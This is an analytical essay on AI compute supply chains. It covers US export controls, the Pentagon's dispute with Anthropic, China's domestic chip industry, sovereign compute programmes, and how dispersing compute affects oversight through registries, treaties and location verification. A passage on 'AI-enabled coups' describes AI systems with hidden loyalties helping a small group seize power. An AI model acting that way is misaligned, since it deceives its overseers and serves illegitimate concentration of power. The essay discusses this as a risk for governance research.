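In January 2026, BIS moved export license applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. Once shipments reach that limit, China can buy more only if American customers buy more too. Foundries also may not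 divert capacity that would otherwise serve American users, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The licence requirement depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are going. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance dated 31 May that exporters need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever its data centre is. According to Quartz (2026), the guidance addressed the question of whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. A Chinese company that builds a data centre in another country gains a second site but remains subject to the same licence requirement.

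### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could still rent accelerators from foreign owners, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

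The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and 760 H100s reach the threshold. That is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. A Chinese developer that stayed below the limit at each site could not train a frontier model at any of them. Linking the sites wouldn't get around the limit because, according to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres count together.

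A data centre that already owns its chips is harder to control than one waiting for a delivery. The rule gives operators that were serving such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threatens operators that plan to expand much more than those that need no more chips. The rule may also increase the American-owned share of foreign data centres. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence that Amazon's data centres in Malaysia do not need.

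Under the same rule, according to Stan, the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries whose governments tolerate evasion. A host country that might have offered Chinese developers a second source would now risk its own trade by doing so.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a test of how far a government can go against a company in its own country. Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts a meeting on 24 February at which Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps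 use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors, so Anthropic had little leverage.

On 27 February Hegseth announced on social media that contractors, suppliers and partners of the US military could not conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". As worded, this covered the companies that supply Anthropic's compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft share a Pentagon cloud contract with Oracle, worth up to $9 billion. If they had followed the order, they could not have kept both the Pentagon and Anthropic as customers.

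The formal designations that followed were much narrower.

| Measure | What it restricted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's public order, 27 February | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked on 26 March; ruled unlawful on 27 August |
| Designation under a defence procurement law, section 3252 | Anthropic's products in purchases for national security systems | Blocked on 26 March; ruled unlawful on 27 August |
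| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law | The military's use of Claude, and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work | Upheld on 25 September; Anthropic sought a rehearing |

The government conceded that the broad order had no basis in statute. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as a secondary boycott, which puts pressure on a company through those who deal with it. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, summarises the Justice Department's position that the narrower designation under section 3252 still let contractors use Claude for other customers, and even as a general tool to write software for a Pentagon system.

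The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on the 2018 law, which defines supply-chain risk differently. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the surviving restrictions as covering military use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. They don't stop a contractor from selling Anthropic computing power for non-Pentagon work. The case was still open as of mid-November because Anthropic had asked for a rehearing by the full court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

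The ruling may still reach further than its formal scope. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes the majority for treating an openly stated contractual restriction as a supply-chain risk without requiring hostile intent. The dissenting judge would have limited the law to deceptive acts of subversion. CCIA is a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, so it has an interest in a narrow reading of the law. But contractors may well avoid a designated company as a precaution. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

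No compute supplier is known to have cut Anthropic off, and the company's supply grew. SpaceX, a large military contractor, agreed in May to rent it a data centre. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter by capefearadvisors, lists a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, recorded in a July filing, and a reported $6.8 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave. By October, Anthropic's compute commitments totalled roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

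Customers were more nervous than suppliers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A customer can switch models fairly easily, but a supplier that dropped Anthropic would have given up one of the world's largest buyers of compute. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon alone is now twelve times the ceiling of the Pentagon cloud contract that four companies share.

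That comparison leaves out the government's other ways of hurting a cloud company, and the broad order was in force for only 27 days before Lin blocked it, so it is hard to know what the suppliers would have done if the courts had upheld it. Lin observed that the Pentagon could have enforced the order quietly by withholding future contracts from companies that ignored it.

Having several suppliers would not have protected Anthropic from a lawful version of that order, because its main cloud providers all do business with the US government. The limits on the defence secretary's powers and a court that could act within weeks gave the company better protection. A foreign company on an American sanctions list usually has much less protection of this kind.

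### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions bar all American companies from providing him services without permission. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

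Microsoft gave a somewhat different account. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the court's sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended services to the court itself. Both statements could be true even if Khan lost his account, and they leave unclear whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision. Microsoft later told The New York Times that it had changed its policies, and that it did not suspend the email accounts of four of the court's judges when the United States sanctioned them in June.

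The court decided that autumn to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German state-owned company. A second American provider would not have solved the court's problem, because that provider would have been bound by the same sanctions. Microsoft has tried to reassure European customers by promising to challenge in court any order to suspend their cloud services, and by storing backup copies of its code in Switzerland. A legal challenge would delay a suspension, but Microsoft would have to obey the order if it lost.

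Other governments can put similar pressure on American companies. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Neither India nor the United States had done so. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara had gone to an Indian court. Customers of a provider that operates worldwide can therefore lose service because of sanctions imposed by any of several governments.

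### China's separate chain

China is trying to make its whole supply of AI chips independent of countries that might refuse to sell. Its government was already subsidising chipmakers before the American export controls, but the controls gave Chinese developers a reason to buy domestic chips. The controls now cover the best accelerators, high-bandwidth memory and much of the equipment for making both, so China has to replace several stages of the supply chain at once.

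Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026. One 910C does roughly 80% as many 8-bit calculations a second as an H100, so 600,000 would equal about 480,000 H100s. All the main designers together shipped more than nine times that much computing power in the last quarter of 2025 alone. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, forecast in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. He supports strict controls, but his 2026 figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's shipments were 4.5% of Nvidia's at the end of 2025.

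American officials have also underestimated Huawei's output. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI's figure for shipments in the last quarter alone is equivalent to about 165,000 910C chips. Some of the chips shipped probably contained processors from TSMC, so shipments in 2025 overstate what the separate supply chain could make.

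| Stage | China's position | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, is rated at about half an H100's 8-bit speed | Huawei must use older manufacturing processes |
| Fabrication | SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips and has begun making some with a process close to 5 nanometres | Low yields |
| Memory | CXMT is preparing to make high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei has designed its own | Small volumes |
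| Equipment | Chinese firms make many tools but no working production machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML may not sell China its most advanced machines |

SMIC has to print its finest layers with older machines that use longer-wavelength light. It exposes a layer several times, with slightly different patterns, to print lines that an extreme ultraviolet machine could print in one exposure. Every extra step takes time and can misalign the pattern. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's AI processors worked, twice the share a year earlier. SMIC doesn't publish yields, and that figure may be out of date.

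Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 accelerators and does about 1.7 times as many calculations a second as Nvidia's previous-generation 72-chip rack, according to SemiAnalysis, but it uses roughly four times as much electricity. China has plenty of power, but it is short of fabs, and a system that needs five times as many chips puts more strain on SMIC.

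Memory may hold China back more than processors do. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary computer memory, could produce about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Each 910C needs eight, so that would be enough for 250,000 accelerators, well under half of Huawei's plan. Huawei could make up the difference with memory of its own design and any stacks left over from those it bought abroad before the United States restricted their export in December 2024.

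Equipment will probably take longest. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generates extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Reuters also reported that China was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. SMIC may get worse tools, but the toolmakers get the practice they need to improve.

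### Whether the controls slowed China down

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that, on 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Both comparisons cover only released models.

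Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, so their models are poor evidence of what Chinese chips can do, and a gap of a few months does not necessarily mean that the controls failed. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025 but went back to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems, according to the Financial Times. It kept Huawei's chips for running the finished model, which is easier than training.

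The controls have also created customers for Chinese chips. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia once had 95% of China's market for advanced AI chips. IDC estimated that Chinese designers supplied about 41% of the accelerators sold there in 2025. If the American share fell from 95% to 59% and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 3, then by the formula for a supplier's leverage, the threatened rise in unit cost falls from 347% to 56%. The true reduction is much smaller, because SMIC and CXMT could not quickly make enough chips to replace the American ones.

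China's government is itself now limiting the use of American chips. In September 2025, its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In January 2026, when the United States allowed H200 sales, Chinese customs officials reportedly held up shipments. This makes sense if the government expects the United States to withdraw export licences again. Imports in the meantime would take orders away from Huawei when it needs them in order to improve.

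The controls have probably both reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers and sped up work on substitutes. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post from a company that installs data-centre hardware, argues that the compute gap between the United States and China has widened. That fits the output figures, though it is impossible to say how much China would have built without the controls. If equipment remains the slowest stage, the United States will keep some leverage into the 2030s, but its leverage over developers that have already moved their software to Huawei's chips may shrink each year.

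### Programmes in Europe, the Gulf and South Korea

Other governments are paying for AI data centres as "sovereign compute". The building is the easiest part to bring under domestic ownership, and a programme that stops there leaves the chips under foreign control.

| Programme | Who owns the site | Who designs the chips | Who makes them | American licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | European consortia, with public money | Probably Nvidia or AMD | TSMC | Not needed for most EU sites at present |
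| UAE campus in Abu Dhabi | G42, an Emirati company | Nvidia | TSMC | Needed, and the US can withdraw it |
| South Korea's order of 2025 | The government and Korean companies | Nvidia | TSMC | Not needed at present |
| Rebellions accelerators | Korean buyers | Rebellions, a Korean company | Samsung | Not needed at present, but American tools give the US a hold |

The European Commission wants to support four or five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Public money would cover about a third of the cost of the computing equipment. By June 2025, the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, for sites in 16 member states. A European operator could keep serving the International Criminal Court or a European developer under American sanctions, provided it had no American owner and did not rely on an American company for an essential service. A cloud company could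 then no longer pressure such customers by threatening to close their accounts, and its government would lose much of the leverage it has through the company.

The gigafactories would not remove American leverage over new chips. No European company sells an accelerator that could replace Nvidia's for training frontier models, and Europe's fastest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The United States came close to limiting the supply in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have limited imports of advanced chips by 17 of the 27 EU countries. The basic allowance was about 50,000 H100s per country up to 2027, half as many as one gigafactory would hold, though approved operators could have had more.

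The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and Morrison Foerster report that BIS rescinded most of it in November 2026. But the rescission kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so a later administration could impose limits on Europe again by changing the licence requirements.

Europe also controls a stage of the supply chain through ASML, and a refusal to deliver its machines would hurt American chipmakers as well as TSMC. Using that leverage would be difficult, because ASML needs American parts and the Dutch government would bear much of the burden of a policy that benefits the whole EU. A gigafactory does not change this leverage.

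The UAE's position is more exposed. G42, a technology group chaired by an Emirati royal, is building the campus where OpenAI planned to be a tenant. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and the Saudi company Humain. The November 2026 rule restored the general licence requirement for a group of countries that includes the UAE.

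To get American technology, G42 had already phased out Chinese hardware, and its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. Owning the campus gives the UAE some protection against a foreign landlord, and its energy and capital make it a valuable partner. But a larger campus full of Nvidia chips could also increase its dependence on the next American export licence. The project adds a site for American developers and does little to weaken American leverage over the UAE.

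South Korea has a better mix of assets. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the government, Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. Korean ownership of the chips makes the country less reliant on foreign cloud companies, but South Korea still depends on Nvidia, TSMC and the US government for the chips as much as Europe does.

Rebellions offers a partial alternative. Samsung makes the processor and the memory for its Rebel-Quad accelerator, so a Korean buyer could keep getting it if Nvidia refused to sell or TSMC stopped production. The chip is mainly for running trained models, and Rebellions is tiny compared with Nvidia. Samsung also relies on American technology, so the US government could block this supply as well.

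South Korea could answer such a threat by withholding the memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make for Nvidia. But the United States has leverage over both companies because they run large memory plants in China with American tools. Introl reports that they now depend on annual licences for those tools, after a standing permission expired. Any dispute over memory would put those plants at risk. It would also force Nvidia to find another supplier, and Micron, the only other large one, has no spare capacity.

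## What dispersed compute would do to the oversight of AI

The main objection to dispersing the supply of compute is that it may remove regulators' best means of controlling AI developers along with suppliers' leverage over buyers, since both depend on the same chokepoints. A government that can stop deliveries of AI chips to a company it wants to coerce can also stop deliveries to a company that is secretly training a dangerous model. A company with a second source beyond that government's reach can still get chips in either case.

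### The case for governing AI through compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the first full case for governing AI through control of compute. Developing AI takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and therefore hard to control, but compute has four properties that help a regulator. It is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can keep a physical chip from a customer. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and work out what they can do. And its supply is concentrated, so rules for a few companies affect nearly every large buyer. Adding suppliers reduces this concentration, but the chips remain easy to detect and count unless they are also spread across many small buildings.

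Sastry and colleagues think regulators need to watch the development of models as well as their use. A finished model runs on far fewer chips than it took to train, and thieves can copy it, so harmful use is hard to find. Governments could require cloud companies to check who their largest customers are and report very large training runs. Governments could also make a developer submit an audit of its model before a cloud company provides the capacity to run it widely.

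Overseeing AI by watching large training runs misses dangerous models that need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ calculations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Each year, better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Sastry and colleagues answer that the most capable models will probably still need the most compute, so a regulator watching large training runs would see new abilities where they first appear.

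Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs in 2024, but by late 2025 other designers supplied about a third of the world's AI computing capacity. A regulator would miss that third if it relied on Nvidia's sales records, but would miss much less if it relied on TSMC's.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order that had made American companies report their largest clusters and training runs. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Union of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European rule applies wherever the chips came from, so it would still work with any number of chip suppliers.

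### Proposals to gather the chips

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, want much stricter control. They think that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

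The limit of 16 chips fits the ban fairly well, because 16 H100s running at half their top 8-bit speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. But they would reach 10²² in about a week, so the limit alone could not enforce the lower threshold.

Scher and colleagues want AI chips kept in a few places because inspectors probably need physical access to verify what the chips are doing. They reject voluntary registration, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. They also reject tracking only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. The world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If inspectors missed 1% of them, those 160,000 could match the largest training run of 2025 in about five weeks.

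*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends starting with incentives, such as tax breaks or infrastructure, for universities and start-ups that put their chips in large data centres. Fewer operators and countries would then have to take part in an agreement. Far fewer inspections could be needed, since 16 million H100-equivalents would fill 160 sites of 100,000 each, or a million clusters of 16.

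The draft treaty would still have trouble with training spread over many sites. Covenant-72B, the model trained over the ordinary internet, already used about half the prohibited amount of compute. Better algorithms are a larger problem, because Scher and colleagues expect the compute needed for a given ability to fall threefold each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do in under four weeks what takes them two years today. The treaty therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, which is much more intrusive than monitoring data centres.

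Gathering chips at 160 known sites would also remove the protection that dispersion was meant to provide, because those sites would be easier targets than thousands of ordinary ones.

### Concentrated compute and concentrated power

Whoever controls the monitored sites would have considerable power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. Soldiers and officials can refuse to take part in a coup, but AI systems that replaced them might be loyal to one leader. Systems might also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people might have sole access to the most powerful ones. Forethought's summary of the same work, *AI-enabled coups*, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters. It concerns future AI that is better than top human experts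 at tasks such as weapons development and cyberattack.

Dispersing compute mainly reduces the danger that one developer alone will have access to the most capable AI. If several developers have comparable systems, one that turned against the government would face others able to resist it. But Davidson and colleagues also discuss concentration within a project, and a second chip supplier would not stop a chief executive from keeping the best model for a few trusted staff. More projects also put more people in a position to attempt a coup. Dispersion probably helps on balance, because a coup is much harder to complete when others have similar AI, but each company would still need internal rules.

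Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could assist authoritarian governments. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligent AI. That is a good answer to a defence of unregulated development, but it is less convincing against a system in which many owners hold compute under common rules. The treaty's council would begin with two governments, which would decide who could train anything above the lower threshold.

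Writers on compute sovereignty worry about dependence on foreign governments. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu argued in 2025 that a country's control over compute depends on where the data centres are, which country's companies own them and which country's companies supply the chips. Sastry and colleagues note that a few countries can decide who receives compute, and that most large cloud data centres for AI are in rich countries.

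A chokepoint improves oversight only if the government that controls it wants to use it for oversight. Past conduct gives some reason to doubt that governments will. The United States has used its power over the chip supply mostly to compete with China, and in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials used threats to demand fewer restrictions on an AI model.

### Whether extra supply speeds up a race

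Another objection is that more suppliers would produce more chips, which would speed up competition and leave less time for safety work. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams neglect safety to finish first, and adding teams can increase the danger. Extra supply could add teams by letting more companies afford to train a frontier model.

How much it would speed up AI overall depends on the amount. With shipments of computing capacity doubling about every nine months, a new source that adds a fraction x to them brings any given level forward by:

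months gained = 9 × log₂(1 + x)

If a new source adds 10% to the supply of compute, each level of supply arrives about five weeks sooner. If it adds 50%, each level arrives a little over five months sooner. For now, a new foundry might add almost nothing, because memory is also in short supply. A source that stays idle until an emergency does not affect the pace before then.

Who gets the chips matters more. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. When the gap is that small, even a modest supply of chips to the country behind could change how much time the leader thinks it has. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that sales of Nvidia's H200 help Chinese developers make up for their shortage of compute in the short term. Foreign data centres seem to help too,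 since Moonshot expects that it would release major models half as often without them.

There is also evidence that restricting supply increases competition. American controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry, and Tang and Tran find that allowing H200 sales has not changed that effort. Scarcity also leads developers to commit to huge purchases years ahead, for fear of losing their place in the queue. Much of any extra supply would go to the leading companies, since they can pay the most.

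Secrecy can make a race worse too. Sastry and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles led to pressure for more American ones. Better records of compute might prevent similar mistakes. But in the 2016 model, danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, and a developer that learns its rival is only a month behind may well neglect safety. Extra compute probably speeds up the race a little in general, and substantially only when it goes to a close rival.

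### Dispersed supply with shared records

The Joint Chiefs of Staff have listed visibility alongside resilience since 2023. They define visibility as access to the data on processes, resources and requirements that commanders need to make decisions. An army with ten depots needs better records than an army with one, but it can keep track of its supplies without moving them all to one depot.

The same approach could preserve some oversight of AI. Suppose five chipmakers of equal size supply the world and one refuses to cooperate with regulators. The other four companies' records still cover 80% of new chips. But if regulators order the chipmakers not to supply a certain developer, the order fails completely if the fifth has enough spare capacity. Dispersion therefore reduces regulators' knowledge of new chips gradually, but it can end their ability to block a developer's supply all at once.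 A 20% gap in the records would still be far too large for a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

A chip registry would record who makes and owns each advanced chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chipmakers report their production and sales to an international body. Inspectors would check these reports, sometimes without warning, against factory logs, customs papers and data-centre purchases. Each chip would also need an identity that nobody could transfer to another chip, and Sastry and colleagues say it is still unclear how to provide one cheaply. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, proposes a smaller version in which companies would notify BIS whenever a controlled chip leaves the United States, moves between other countries or changes owner.

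The paperwork for a chip registry would probably cost little, since chipmakers already record their sales. Inspections, and the search for chips sold before the registry began, would cost much more. New chipmakers would be a manageable problem, because leading-edge fabs are so expensive that even a well-dispersed industry would have few of them. Deciding who keeps the records would be harder. An international registry would hold the location of every large cluster, which spies and military planners would like to have. National registries that shared only totals would reveal less, but each government would have to trust the others' totals.

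**Location verification.** Concentrated production has not prevented smuggling, because chips pass through server makers, distributors and resellers before reaching users. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who worked with two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to compare ways of locating chips. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met their standards for security and accuracy. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did in all of the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated.

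In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. At the speed of light in optical fibre, a reply that takes two milliseconds shows that the chip is within 200 kilometres. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. But a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device reply from the approved location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 32 H100s.

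Nvidia has begun to use such checks. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its free location software, Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Anthropic rents over twice that many at one site in Memphis. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and that CSET estimates location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Checks that accurate can distinguish Malaysia from China but not two neighbouring data centres, and they don't show what a chip is calculating.

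The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering, would make some form of verification compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told a sponsor of the bill that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Companies might also be able to comply using weaker methods than pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic" audits, so an owner who knew the date could move chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

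The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only about credible signs of diversion or tampering. This limits government surveillance, but Nvidia, which already decides who gets chips first, would also know where its customers' hardware is. An independent record-keeper would avoid adding to Nvidia's leverage over its customers.

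Foreign buyers may distrust location checks no matter who keeps the data. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently because of the proposed tracking laws. Nvidia responded that its chips contain no "kill switches", and checking location by timing a chip's reply doesn't require one. But if buyers switched to Huawei anyway, regulators would know less about those buyers than before.

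Governments that control important stages of the compute supply chain could agree to license large sales under the same conditions, such as reporting and safety tests. A developer that failed the tests could not get its chips from another participating country. To prevent abuse, the governments could also agree that none of them would cut off a buyer that met the conditions unless several others consented. Governments could still stop dangerous projects, but it would be harder for one country to coerce another.

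The Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, is a partial precedent. Its members consult one another before approving a sale that another member has refused. Compute licensing would need a common list of chips and a way to share refusals, and each national licensing office could keep its own records. The main drawback would be political, because the United States can already stop most sales alone and would have to give up power in return for cooperation it now gets mostly by pressure. Joint decisions would also be slow, which matters because a large training run may take only a few months.

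### Which kinds of dispersion harm oversight most

The effect on oversight depends on what a buyer or government disperses.

| Kind of dispersion | Effect on records | Effect on the power to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A second site with the same owner, such as TSMC in Arizona | Almost none | Almost none |
| A second company that the same governments can reach, such as Samsung | One more company has to report | Small, because the governments can give both companies the same order |
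| An independent source in a country that shares the licensing rules | Depends on sharing data | The governments have to act together |
| Chips sold to thousands of small owners | Large gaps | Nobody can withhold chips already delivered |
| A separate supply chain outside the rules | No records unless its government agrees | Lost for any buyer that chain can supply |

A second TSMC site or a second foundry such as Samsung would do little to weaken oversight, but neither would protect a buyer against the American government. Providing that protection conflicts with oversight. Any source that lets a law-abiding European company keep operating under American sanctions would also let a reckless developer keep operating despite an American safety order, unless the source's own government enforces similar rules.

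China's separate supply chain is the hardest case for oversight. As it grows, limits on Chinese developers will depend more on China's consent, and Chinese officials are unlikely to accept inspections that American companies don't also face.
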